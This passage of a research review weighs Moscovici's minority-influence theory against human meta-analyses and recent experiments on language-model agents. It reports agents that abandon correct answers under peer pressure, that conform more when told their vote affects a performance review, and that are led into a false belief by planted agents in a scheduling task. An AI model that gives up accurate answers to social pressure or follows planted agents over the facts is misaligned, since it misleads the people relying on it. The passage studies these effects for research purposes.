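The results support part of Moscovici's theory. Minorities do change people's private answers, and their effect is largest on indirect questions about related issues. This is unlikely to be only because people hold weaker opinions on those issues, since weaker opinions should also be easier for majorities to change, and majorities lost their advantage on these questions.

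But the theory predicts that minorities will have more private influence than majorities, and they did not have more on any of the three measures. They had less influence on direct private questions and at most matched majorities on indirect ones. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, adds that minorities often have no influence even on indirect measures.

The meta-analysis also challenges Moscovici's explanation for why people hide their agreement. If people only feared that others would see them as deviant, they would have agreed with minorities more in private than in public, but they agreed about equally in both. Wood and colleagues concluded that people don't want to think of themselves as siding with a deviant group, even if nobody else will know. In the class debating its exam, a student with this concern would vote against the oral exam even on an unsigned ballot, but might still support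 seminar presentations.

This reluctance depended on the type of minority. People agreed with a socially unusual group, such as an international feminist organisation, less on direct questions than on indirect ones. They agreed about equally on both when the minority was only a statistic, such as the 18% of people who hold some view. The pattern Moscovici considered typical of minorities therefore didn't appear in many of the experiments that defined a minority by numbers alone.

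The meta-analysis gave more support to his view of consistency, since minorities had more influence when people perceived them as especially consistent. But people may have rated a minority as more consistent because it had persuaded them.

### Majorities and private change

In the meta-analysis, majorities had more influence than minorities even on direct private questions, which contradicts Moscovici's claim that majorities gain only compliance. Experiments with Asch's line task also count against this claim. Wood cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Bond and Smith that found no more agreement with the majority in public than in private. Asch had found much more agreement in public, but only 14 of his students gave their answers privately, in writing.

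People may privately agree with a majority because its members persuaded them with good arguments, but private agreement can also begin as a wish to get along with others. In a 1998 experiment by Lundgren and Prislin, participants who wanted to make a good impression on a discussion partner chose to read arguments that supported the partner's view and produced more thoughts in its favour. When they later gave their opinions privately, they kept the views they had expressed to the partner. A student who wants to please eighteen classmates might likewise read only the case for written exams and end up sincerely believing it.

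Lundgren and Prislin's participants thought about the issue, but social pressure affected what they thought about. This complicates the usual interpretation of private measures, because researchers have often assumed that agreement which persists in private must come from careful thought about the issue, and that agreement which disappears was a response to social pressure. Privacy also does not remove other people's influence. Wood describes a 1987 study by Baldwin and Holmes in which women who had been asked to think about two older relatives later said they did not much like a sexually explicit text, although they read it in a supposedly unrelated setting.

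People can also change their answers because they reinterpret the question. In their 1996 experiments, Wood and colleagues used ambiguous statements such as "Sex of employees should be considered in promotion". In an earlier group of 60 students, 53% took this to mean sex discrimination. Another 29% thought it meant promoting the best person unless the job required particular physical skills, such as strength. Most students opposed the statement.

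The main participants learned that American students at their university, supposedly 87% of the student body, had expressed the opposite opinion to theirs in a survey. Only participants who considered being a student there important to their identity moved towards the majority's opinion. The shift depended on how they interpreted the statement. Someone could therefore come to agree that sex "should be considered" by deciding that the statement was about physical strength, while remaining just as opposed to discrimination.

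The researchers measured how strongly participants identified with the university rather than assigning it, so strong and weak identifiers may have differed in other ways. They also excluded 98 of the original 198 people for giving moderate answers about their identity, so the results compare only people at the two extremes. They excluded another 10 for not paying attention to the information.

In a second experiment, participants learned that a minority group shared their opinion. Those who strongly wanted not to resemble the group changed their opinion to differ from it, again by reinterpreting the issue. So a minority can move private judgments away from its own position. The reinterpretation also means that researchers studying conversion have to check what people take a question to mean before treating a new answer as a new belief.

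### Newer evidence and what is missing

The clearest later support for Moscovici's original pattern comes from 2003 studies by Tafani and three colleagues of how people define drugs. They arranged majority and minority factions as in the 1976 colour experiment, but had them argue for a different definition of a drug. They measured open influence by counting the participants who followed the faction at least once, and latent influence by comparing the features that participants treated as central to the idea of a drug before and after the discussion.

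In the first study, both the majority and the minority had open influence, but the majority had more. The minority changed participants' underlying definitions more than the majority did, and the majority's effect on these definitions did not differ from the effect of having no source. A second study found the same differences. Ten days later, the minority's effect on the definitions was still significant and the majority's was not. This doesn't by itself prove that the two delayed effects differed, but the immediate comparisons tested the difference directly.

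These studies avoid several problems of the afterimage work. The minority was in the room, and the measure concerned an idea, which people can reconsider without any change in what they see. But the results conflict with the average result of the 97 experiments, in which minorities did not have more influence than majorities on indirect measures. This may be because many of those experiments presented the minority only as a percentage or a written message, but independent researchers would need to repeat the drug studies to find out.

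There seems to be no meta-analysis of minority influence later than the one from 1994, which leaves out well over half of the 271 studies that Prislin counted up to 2020. Bond's 2005 analysis covered only majorities in Asch's task. No one appears to have published a replication of the colour experiments that was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their predictions and analysis before collecting data.

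No published study appears to have tested whether journals have favoured positive results on minority influence, either. Such a bias would matter most for indirect measures, since researchers can choose which related questions to report. Journals did publish the failed afterimage replications, which challenged a famous experiment, but a finding that a minority had no effect on some related opinion would have been less interesting.

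## Whether the theory's assumptions fit language-model agents

Moscovici's theory assumes that people notice a disagreement, read persistence as conviction, avoid siding with a minority in public and check its claim for themselves. It also assumes that their new opinion lasts after the minority has gone. Language-model agents may do only some of these things, so if a planted minority changed their answers, something other than conversion might explain the change. Most of the relevant experiments on agents copy Asch's design, in which the majority is wrong, so they test the assumptions without testing minority influence itself.

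### Three views of whether the theory transfers

One view is that the theory applies to agents because models learned from human writing, which contains many examples of people holding to their views, giving in to others and changing their minds. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), for example, reports that neutral agents drifted towards a few persistently biased ones and describes this as consistent with Moscovici's account.

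Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) take the opposing view in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, writing that a language model has "no reputation to protect, no cost for standing alone". Moscovici thought people keep their agreement with a minority private because they fear being seen as deviant. An agent without that fear should give the same answer in public and in private.

Agents might also behave as people do, but for different reasons. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to reward agreement, so a model may learn to agree in general. Repeating an answer in the prompt may also change a model's reply, no matter who gave that answer.

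Hu and Qu (2026) tested the effect of repeated text without speakers in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six small open models answered a question, read six lines that each asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again. When the lines had no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. They abandoned 57.4% when the lines came from numbered people and 79.4% when they came from a panel of experts. The rate was only 15.2% when the lines named an option that did not exist, so the models were not simply copying any letter they read.

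Agents adopting their peers' answer in an experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that the peers mattered. The largest of these models had 9 billion parameters, and bigger ones may behave differently, although among the three Qwen models the larger ones were more susceptible. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar result for users who dispute a short factual answer. The alternative answer they state accounts for almost all of the effect, and their disagreement adds little.

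The three views overlap. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learned human group behaviour from their training text without the motives behind it. If so, an agent could act as if it had a reputation.

### Whether agents register the disagreement

In Moscovici's theory, influence begins with conflict. But models often change an answer when nobody has disagreed with them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions on which they disagreed, each agent then answered again in three separate calls. In the first it only reconsidered its own answer, in the second it also saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well.

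The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% after seeing their peers' answers, and 50.6% after seeing the reasoning too. Of the answers that changed after agents saw their peers' answers, 55.1% also changed when the agents reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues therefore counted a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing it. By this measure, agents conformed in 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which they had kept their answer when alone.

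This supports the view that much apparent influence has other causes, but it leaves a sizeable effect that reconsideration can't explain. Some of that effect may be chance, because each agent reconsidered alone only once, and identical calls to GPT-4o disagreed 22.4% of the time on another set of questions. Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%, compared with 47.8% after it saw its peers' answers.

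In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) looked for signs of conflict inside the model, using questions that depend on an intermediate fact. For example, naming the capital of someone's home country depends on knowing the country. Agents that gave in to a unanimous wrong majority still represented the intermediate facts behind both their own original answer and the majority's. This doesn't show that the model represented the two facts as conflicting, because, as Ni points out, it can work out the original fact from the question alone.

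A person who notices a conflict usually becomes less sure, at least for a while. Hu and Qu's models showed little sign of this. They gave an average probability of 0.90 to the correct answers they later dropped, and 0.92 to the wrong answers that replaced them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' reported confidence rose during discussion, by 10.49 points when they ended up wrong and 5.54 points when they ended up right. These measurements can't rule out doubt along the way, and a converted person may be confident too. But the measurements provide no evidence of the unresolved conflict that the theory needs.

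### Whether persistence looks like conviction

In the theory, a minority that refuses to give way appears committed to its view. Hu and Qu found little evidence that repetition alone has this effect on models. In a test with two of their models, the models gave up 91.6% of their correct answers after reading a single line with no speaker, but only 74.7% after reading six copies of it. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like a disturbance in the text. When each line came from a different named speaker, the figure rose from 51.3% with one speaker to 62.7% with six.

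Persuasion over several turns is a closer test than a line without a speaker, which can't express anyone's conviction. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that the first of three persuasive turns often changed a model's stance and that later turns had less and less effect. If models responded to persistence as a sign of conviction, the later turns might have had more effect. However, weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct remained more persuadable in the later turns. Neither experiment compared a source that held its position with one that wavered.

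### Whether open deviance has a cost

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested whether models conform more when others can see their votes. They asked each model whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. The prompt told the model that it was in a meeting with nineteen other people and privately preferred one fruit, and that the few people it had asked all preferred the other. One more sentence told it either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its name and vote. They ran each version 120 times on each of six models.

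Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often on the named ballot. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to it, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Mentioning the review increased conformity in five models, and mentioning future work with the same colleagues increased it in four. Telling the model that its colleagues had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting, which gave it a reason to trust their judgment, also increased conformity in five. Only Llama-3.1-8B responded to none of these changes.

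These results weaken the view that agents have nothing to lose. Although a model has no career, a sentence describing what it could lose was enough to change its vote. The results also support the view that human patterns transfer to agents, although the researchers supplied both the preference and the potential loss. A group of agents whose instructions mention neither visibility nor evaluation may face no such pressure.

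Bito and colleagues also compared how the named ballot and the well-informed colleagues changed the internal representations of Llama-3.1-70B. The two changes pointed in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers, and they took this as a sign that normative and informational conformity have different mechanisms. But a sentence about ballots and a sentence about wall colours would probably produce different representations even if neither affected the vote.

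The model consulted a small share of the people at the meeting, but nothing indicated to it that the others disagreed with them. The design therefore can't test Moscovici's prediction that a public vote discourages support for a known minority.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, found a similar effect of visibility on questions with correct answers. They gave twelve open models simple visual tasks, such as choosing which of two coloured squares matched a third, and used only images that the models always judged correctly when alone. They then listed other participants' wrong answers in the prompt and told the model whether the group would see its answer. Most models made more errors when the answer was visible. The largest difference was nearly 20%, for Gemma 3 27B, and a few models showed no reliable difference. The researchers used 100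 pairs of prompts with different wordings, so the wording of any one prompt is unlikely to explain the result.

Agents also conform when their instructions don't encourage it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that removing an instruction to fit in lowered conformity by about 14 percentage points but did not end it. In *Reading the Room* (2026), newcomers to a community of debating agents copied the members' behaviour without working out whether it was a community rule. They kept copying when the researchers penalised excessive imitation. An agent that copied others to avoid a penalty should have stopped, so some of this conformity looks more like imitation than fear of deviance.

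### Whether agents check the claim or count the voices

If agents validate a claim, its content should matter more than the number of agents who support it. But Bellina and colleagues found that most of their models made steadily more errors as the list of wrong answers grew to ten, and some came close to always agreeing with the group. In a few models, errors levelled off after three or four wrong answers, as they did among people in Asch's experiments. Models also conformed more when the colours were harder to tell apart, but greater confidence in the correct answer did not consistently make them conform less.

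Disagreement within the group had a large effect too. With Qwen2.5 32B, making a fifth of the listed answers correct markedly reduced errors, and making half of them correct almost eliminated the group's influence. Bellina and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responds to social disagreement, not just to the prompt's design. But replacing wrong answers with correct ones also changes how often each answer appears in the text, so repetition could also explain the result.

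Bellina and colleagues conclude that their results fit social impact theory. Scientists and judges had more influence than children, and answers from participants "right here" had more than answers from participants ten metres away. Distance has no bearing on whether two colours match, and a model isn't physically near any of the participants, so it probably learned the association between closeness and influence from human writing. This supports the view that human patterns transfer to models, but social impact theory, which predicts this pattern, is a rival of Moscovici's theory.

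Soffer and colleagues got a different result with a single dissenter. They gave twelve open models questions that each model had answered correctly alone, and showed them the answers of seven scripted peers. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. When one peer gave the correct answer instead, the models adopted the wrong answer 14.1% of the time on average, not a significant change. In Asch's experiments, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

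The average combines different results for large and small models. For models with at least 27 billion parameters, the rate fell from 7.1% to 6.0% with one correct peer and to 1.3% with three. For the two smallest models, it rose from 27.8% to 29.2% with one correct peer and was still 15.2% with three. It fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven peers were correct, so these models may have been following the majority. Bellina and colleagues found a strong effect of dissent in a model with 32 billion parameters, so model size may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

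Hao and colleagues found a similar dependence on numbers in GPT-4o. They chose 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and controlled which answers its four peers gave. After seeing only those answers, the agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A lone correct peer had some influence, but most of the improvement came when there were as many correct peers as wrong ones. However, an agent that sees only answers has little other evidence to use, so counting them may be reasonable.

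Adding agents to a group doesn't always increase its influence. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that conformity in Llama3-70B fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of agreeing agents fell from six to three. But in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ten participants often had no more influence than five. All the frontier models conformed, but hardly at all when the suggested answer was far from anything they would have produced themselves, so the plausibility of a claim can also limit a group's influence.

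To find out whether reasons matter as well, Hao and colleagues gave agents a wrong answer from a single peer and varied what came with it. They used 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates below are higher than in an ordinary debate. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
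| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that the answer was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that did not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the answer more often with specific reasoning than with general text. Psychologists use similar comparisons to test whether people examine an argument, and the result suggests that a message's content affects models. But GPT-4o was also swayed by text with no relevant argument, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less swayed by such text than by a bare assertion. The specific reasoning was also about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) longer than the general text, so length may account for some of the difference. Even if the models examined the reasoning, they often failed to detect that it was wrong. And because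 the experiment used only one peer, it can't show whether a minority prompts more examination than a majority, as conversion theory claims.

### Whether the source's group matters

Self-categorisation theory predicts that agents will be influenced more by sources they regard as similar to themselves. Soffer and colleagues tested this by telling each model which group it belonged to and labelling its seven peers as members of the same group or another one. The groups were AI assistants and humans in one version, model families in another, and simply Blue and Green in a third. The table shows how often models adopted their peers' unanimous wrong answer. When nobody had a label, they did so 13.3% of the time.

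| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Neither the increase for the model's own family nor the decrease for humans was statistically significant compared with having no labels. Both changes were in the same direction as in a 1990 experiment on people, in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% with the participants' own group and fell to 8% with another group. The models' increase was much smaller.

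This supports the view that human patterns transfer. It is hard to explain by a trained habit of agreeing, which would not make a model agree less with Group Green than with unlabelled participants. If training had mainly taught models to please people, they should also have followed humans more readily than they followed other AI systems.

Bellina and colleagues found less conformity when the other participants were called "chatbots", which seems to contradict Soffer and colleagues' result for AI assistants. But Bellina and colleagues didn't tell the model in that test that it was a chatbot too, so the word may have suggested low authority instead of shared membership. When they assigned the model to a group, it conformed more with members of the same group, by up to about 60%.

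Group labels also changed the effect of a lone dissenter. When six peers from the model's own group were wrong and an outsider gave the correct answer, conformity rose to 21.4%, compared with 16.7% when all seven peers were wrong. When the correct dissenter came from the model's own group, conformity was 16.4%. A dissenting outsider can therefore strengthen the majority's influence, as self-categorisation theory might lead one to expect. But shared membership didn't make the dissenter persuasive, whereas in David and Turner's experiments minorities had latent influence when they came from people's own group.

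Most of these differences disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%, and which group the majority belonged to no longer made a significant difference on average. Soffer and colleagues think a statistical habit may be easier to override than an evolved motive. If so, experiments where agents answer with only a single letter may exaggerate how much group identity matters in a discussion.

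### Whether the change lasts

Conversion should last after the minority is gone, but an agent can carry a change forward only through the text it receives later. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) examined whether changes of stance lasted through eight unrelated exchanges. For the GPT and Mistral models, lasting changes were more common with every persuasion tactic than with none, and appeals to authority and evidence had the largest effect. The Llama model made lasting changes most often when nobody had tried to persuade it, so for that model a lasting change is weak evidence of influence.

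A change of opinion that survives a distraction is also weak evidence of conversion if the persuasive message is still in the text the model reads, because the model can respond to the message again each time. A stricter test would delete the discussion, leave the agent only the notes it had written, and ask it about a related issue that the minority never mentioned.

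## Whether consistency gives a minority of agents its influence

A planted agent that never changes its answer could influence a group for two reasons. The ordinary agents might take its persistence as a sign of conviction and reconsider its claim, as Moscovici thought people do. Or they might drift towards the average of the answers they read, which the planted agent keeps pulling its way regardless of how they interpret its persistence. To tell whether agents infer conviction, researchers have to compare a steady minority with one that wavers, as the 1969 colour experiment did, or with one whose answers follow a pattern, as the 1974 study did. Nearly all experiments on agents have used minorities that never waver.

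### Fifty agents and a minority that never moves

In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Omran Berjawi, Giuseppe Fenza and Rida Khatoun cite the 1969 experiment to explain their results. They had 50 agents, all using the small model Llama 3.2, discuss four policy topics. Agents gave their opinions on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Ordinary agents started at −1, 0 or +1, chosen at random. Up to ten planted agents stayed at +2 throughout but wrote a new justification each time.

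In each of ten rounds, every ordinary agent read its own previous opinion and justification, along with the current opinions and justifications of the other 49 agents. It could then change its opinion by at most one point. The researchers ran each combination of topic and minority size 15 times. The table shows how far ordinary agents moved towards +2 on average.

| Planted agents | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action |
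|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| 10, minus the shift with none | 1.47 | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

Without planted agents, the ordinary agents moved a long way towards agreement on three of the topics. After subtracting that drift, the effect of ten planted agents is still more than a point, which is large for a fifth of the group. Two planted agents added much less, between 0.23 and 0.37 points on three topics, and on climate the ordinary agents moved less with two planted agents than with none.

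The subtraction may understate the minority's influence on the topics with a strong drift, because agents that start near zero can't move much more than two points. But on those topics the planted agents were pushing the model in the direction it already leaned. Berjawi and his colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with planted agents at −2, which would show whether a minority can also move the model against its leaning.

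The immigration figures warrant some caution. An agent's shift and its final distance from +2 should add up to its starting distance, which averages about 2 when starting opinions are drawn evenly. With two planted agents, the published immigration figures add up to 2.40. Either the other agents started well below neutral and so had further to move, or the figures contain an error.

### What the agents could see

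The larger problem for the link to Moscovici is that the ordinary agents apparently could not see persistence, because the prompt gave them the other agents' current opinions but not their earlier ones. An agent could see that ten others strongly agreed in this round, which is synchronic consistency, but not that the same ten had done so in every earlier round. The women in the 1969 experiment, by contrast, could hear the same two people repeat themselves.

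The speed of the change doesn't suggest that the minority gradually wore down resistance either. Most of it came within three rounds, the shortest time in which an agent limited to one point a round can get from −1 to +2. Agents also had an instruction that their new opinion "must differ from the previous one by at most one category step", which a small model might read as a request to change its opinion.

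Berjawi and his colleagues compared their agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a formula in which each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its original opinion and the current opinions of others. With ten planted agents, the formula produced a shift of only 0.47. They concluded that discussion in words amplifies a minority's influence. But they had set the formula to give an agent's original opinion half the weight, while the language-model agents saw their latest opinion but not their original one.

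Without that anchor, averaging gives a very different result. Suppose each ordinary agent simply adopts the average of the other 49 opinions, ten of which are fixed at +2. The distance between the ordinary agents' average and +2 then shrinks to 39/49 of its size in every round. Starting from a distance of 2, the shift after ten rounds is:

2 × (1 − (39/49)^10) ≈ 1.80

AI safety gives the clearest comparison because it was the only topic on which agents did not drift by themselves. Ten planted agents moved the others by 1.49 points, less than the 1.80 that averaging predicts. Two planted agents moved them by 0.25, when averaging predicts 0.68. A steady minority therefore had less influence on the language-model agents than it would have had on agents that only averaged opinions. Averaging doesn't fully describe what happened, since it would have produced only about half of its total shift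 in the first three rounds. But the size of the shift gives no reason to think that the agents took the minority's persistence as a sign of conviction.

Other evidence suggests that agents follow the average closely. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) fitted a similar formula to groups choosing cards in a reasoning task and found that agents moved towards their peers' average choice more strongly than people did.

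### Whether the wording converged first

Berjawi and his colleagues also report that ordinary agents adopted the minority's language more fully than its opinions. They compared every ordinary agent's final justification with those of the planted agents, using a model that turns texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Similarity rose steadily with the size of the minority on all four topics. They warn that someone who read only the text of such a discussion would overestimate how much the agents agreed.

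This would differ from conversion, in which people come to share a minority's view while still talking like the majority, but the evidence is thin. Similarity between texts and movement on a five-point scale have no common unit, so it is unclear what it means for one to converge more than the other. The researchers point to groups with four or six planted agents, where they describe the change of opinion as moderate, but on three topics it was already between 1.05 and 1.88 points. They also report a similarity score for groups with no planted agents, although their formula compares each text with the planted agents' texts and is undefined without them.

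The study measured similarity only in the last round, so its results don't show whether agents picked up the wording before the opinion. Each agent also gave its rating and justification in a single message that all the others could read, so neither was private.

### When the answer matters more than the number of supporters

In one experiment, whether a minority survived depended on which answer it gave, although agents could see only its size and not how it behaved. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents how they had supposedly answered a yes-or-no question and what percentage of their peers had given the opposite answer, then asked for a final answer. When the question was "Is your feeling toward green energy positive because of its financial benefits?", agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, gave up a "yes" half the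 time once 55% of their peers disagreed, but kept a "no" until 95% disagreed.

The researchers then put that question to networks of 100 agents, 20 of which started with the minority answer. When the minority answer was "yes", it disappeared within about five rounds in every run on all ten networks. When it was "no", three networks never reached agreement, including the one in which every agent was connected to every other.

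The two thresholds explain what happened in the fully connected network. Agents in a "yes" minority face about 80% disagreement, well above the 55% that makes them switch. Agents in a "no" minority face the same disagreement but switch only at 95%, and their opponents face only about 20%, so neither side switches. The "no" minority won no one over, and it survived because the model leans toward "no" on this question.

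Agents sometimes held "yes" more firmly than "no". When the questions asked what the model valued about green energy, agents gave up a "no" at 63% disagreement and a "yes" only at 85%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested only one question on the networks, so their results don't show how often a minority's answer will protect it from the majority's influence.

They also repeated part of the first test with GPT-4o-mini, which switched its answer when between 40% and 50% of its peers disagreed. They describe this as closer to minority influence, since the model switched before the peers that disagreed were a majority. But the researchers had assigned the agent its previous answer, and a model that tends to answer "no" may need little disagreement to switch from an assigned "yes".

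Content matters similarly in experiments on conventions, in which agents meet in pairs and try to settle on the same word. Researchers plant "committed" agents that always use a rival word, and measure what share of the population must be committed for everyone else to switch. According to *Indirect tipping* (2026), that share depends on which word the population already uses and which one the committed agents promote. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) therefore tests every pair of words in both directions, a precaution that the policy discussions lacked. Because committed agents never waver, these experiments can't show how much influence an agent would lose by wavering.

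### People who cannot tell which partner is which

Some of the most relevant evidence on unsteady agents comes from groups that include people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members described the same abstract shape to a randomly chosen, anonymous partner, then saw the partner's description and a score for its similarity to their own. Consensus, measured as the similarity of all 24 final descriptions, was 0.695 when every member was a person and 0.534 when eight were agents, because the people and the agents settled on different ways of describing the shape.

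The eight agents used a model with 32 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced it with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, consensus rose to 0.725. Chen and colleagues explain that the smaller model's descriptions did not stay stable from round to round, so it had less influence and the people converged among themselves. This fits the idea that a minority needs consistency. But a smaller model may also write less useful descriptions, or its agents may resemble one another less, and either could weaken its influence.

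Chen and colleagues tested stability more directly by changing the agents' instructions while keeping the larger model. Agents told to hold on to their own descriptions lowered consensus by 9.6% compared with agents given no such instruction. They also calculated how much the agents contributed to the ideas in the final descriptions, such as seeing the shape as a rabbit or as a set of triangles, and divided this by how much the agents contributed to the vocabulary. The ratio rose from 0.599 to 1.304 with persistent agents and fell to 0.342 with agents told to adopt their partners' expressions.

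They conclude that persistence gave agents more control over the ideas but made it harder for the group to agree. The ratio alone doesn't show that agents gained control, because it also rises if people pick up fewer of the agents' words. Judging by the numbers of people and agents in the statistical tests, the study also seems to have tried each proportion of agents with only one group. Since members of a group influence one another, a difference between two conditions may come mostly from differences between the groups themselves.

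Even if persistence increased the agents' influence, people can't have been responding to any one partner's conviction, because they did not know who their partner was. They could notice only that similar descriptions kept appearing. Eight copies of one model produce this repetition almost automatically, since they tend to describe a shape alike even before interacting with anyone.

### One person facing three agents

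*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could follow each agent's position. The 127 participants, recruited online, discussed two statements with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other concerned a preference or value, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the discussion and after each of its four rounds.

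In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant while the other two agreed with the participant. The third condition began like the minority condition, but one supporting agent changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth, so the minority became a majority.

On the value statements, opinions moved by about 11 points in all three conditions. The table gives the results for the factual statements. Its first two columns of results are averages over the four rounds, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models.

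| Agents opposing the participant | Change in either direction | Net change towards the opposing side | Participants who switched sides at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31 points | 12 points | 46.3% |
| One throughout | 24 points | 13 points | 25.6% |
| One, then two, then three | 18 points | 3 points | 37.2% |

By the last round, the majority had produced more change in either direction than the lone dissenter (g = 0.75) or the spreading minority (g = 1.04), where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. But that change includes people who moved further away from the agents. Net movement towards the opposing side did not differ reliably between conditions, and the lone dissenter's average was at least as large as the majority's. The differences in switching sides could also be due to chance (p = .139).

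Participants who faced a lone dissenter and those who faced a spreading minority had the same experience for the first two rounds. Yet after the first round, the majority had produced significantly more change than the spreading minority (g = 0.68), but not significantly more than the lone dissenter. The participants in the lone-dissenter and spreading-minority conditions must have differed by chance, which makes their later differences hard to interpret.

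Lee and Lee see signs of conversion in the minority condition, because 14 of 43 participants there (32.6%) had moved towards the dissenter's side at every measurement, compared with 10 of 41 (24.4%) in the majority condition. But participants' ratings of how far they had answered against their true beliefs, and of how far their beliefs had really changed, did not differ by condition. The experiment also had no later test and no question on a related topic, where a minority's influence should appear according to conversion theory.

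Participants rated the agents in the minority condition as more trustworthy than those in the majority condition, and the researchers interpret this as participants giving the dissenter credit. However, the researchers averaged the ratings of all three agents, two of which had agreed with the participant. The dissenter scored slightly lower than the other two.

Participants' written explanations of their reasoning are closer to Moscovici's account. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a follow-up, reports that some participants dismissed the supporting agents as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. In Moscovici's theory, people make a similar inference when they watch a minority hold its position. The follow-up also reports that the lone dissenter changed opinions the least, which conflicts with the first article's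 figures, where the spreading minority changed them the least.

Other participants said that exact dates and definitions had persuaded them, and that a dissenter seemed just stubborn if it repeated itself or stayed vague. As in the 1974 study, repetition alone did not convince them. But the dissenter kept its position in every session, so the experiment can't show whether a dissenter that wavered would have been less persuasive. The majority also had three times as many opposing messages as the lone dissenter, which gave it more chances to offer a persuasive detail.

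### A test that holds the messages constant

No published study appears to vary an agent minority's consistency while keeping its arguments and number of messages the same. Among the closest studies, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* varied whether peers had been right in earlier discussions, but those peers formed a majority. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents information about a source's reliability and track record instead of letting them watch it keep or change its position.

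Holding the messages constant matters because repetition alone can sustain a belief, whatever the speaker's manner. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a meeting-scheduling task in which planted agents convinced others that a participant was travelling all week. Deleting the message that had seemed most necessary to this false belief left 50% of the false answers in place, because other messages made the same claim.

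A better test could use the class debating its exam. Suppose a researcher scripts four of the twenty agents. The other sixteen are ordinary agents that favour a written exam when each is asked alone. The group discusses twelve courses, one per round, and every round includes two scripted messages for an oral exam and two for a written one.

In the steady version, Agents 3 and 8 send all the messages supporting the oral exam, and Agents 12 and 17 send all those supporting the written one. In the wavering version, the same 48 messages appear in the same order, but the program shuffles the senders' names, so each of the four agents supports the oral exam in six rounds and the written exam in six. An agent that counts or averages what it reads should end up with the same opinion in both versions. An agent that takes keeping to a position as a sign of conviction should move further towards the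 oral exam in the steady version.

The shuffling also means that four different agents support the oral exam at some point, instead of two. Hu and Qu's models gave way more often when more named speakers made the same claim, so the extra supporters should increase the minority's influence in the wavering version. If the steady minority still had more influence, the result would be even more convincing.

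The researcher can test a patterned minority with only Agents 3 and 8, which support an oral exam for the six courses taught through discussion and a written one for the six taught through problem sets. In the comparison version, they send the same 24 messages, but the program assigns the messages to courses at random. The arguments therefore have to suit any course, such as the argument that an examiner can ask a follow-up question. The two versions then differ only in whether the pair's answers follow a rule. Half of the runs should reverse the rule, since agents might otherwise agree with the pair just because an oral exam makes sense for a discussion course.

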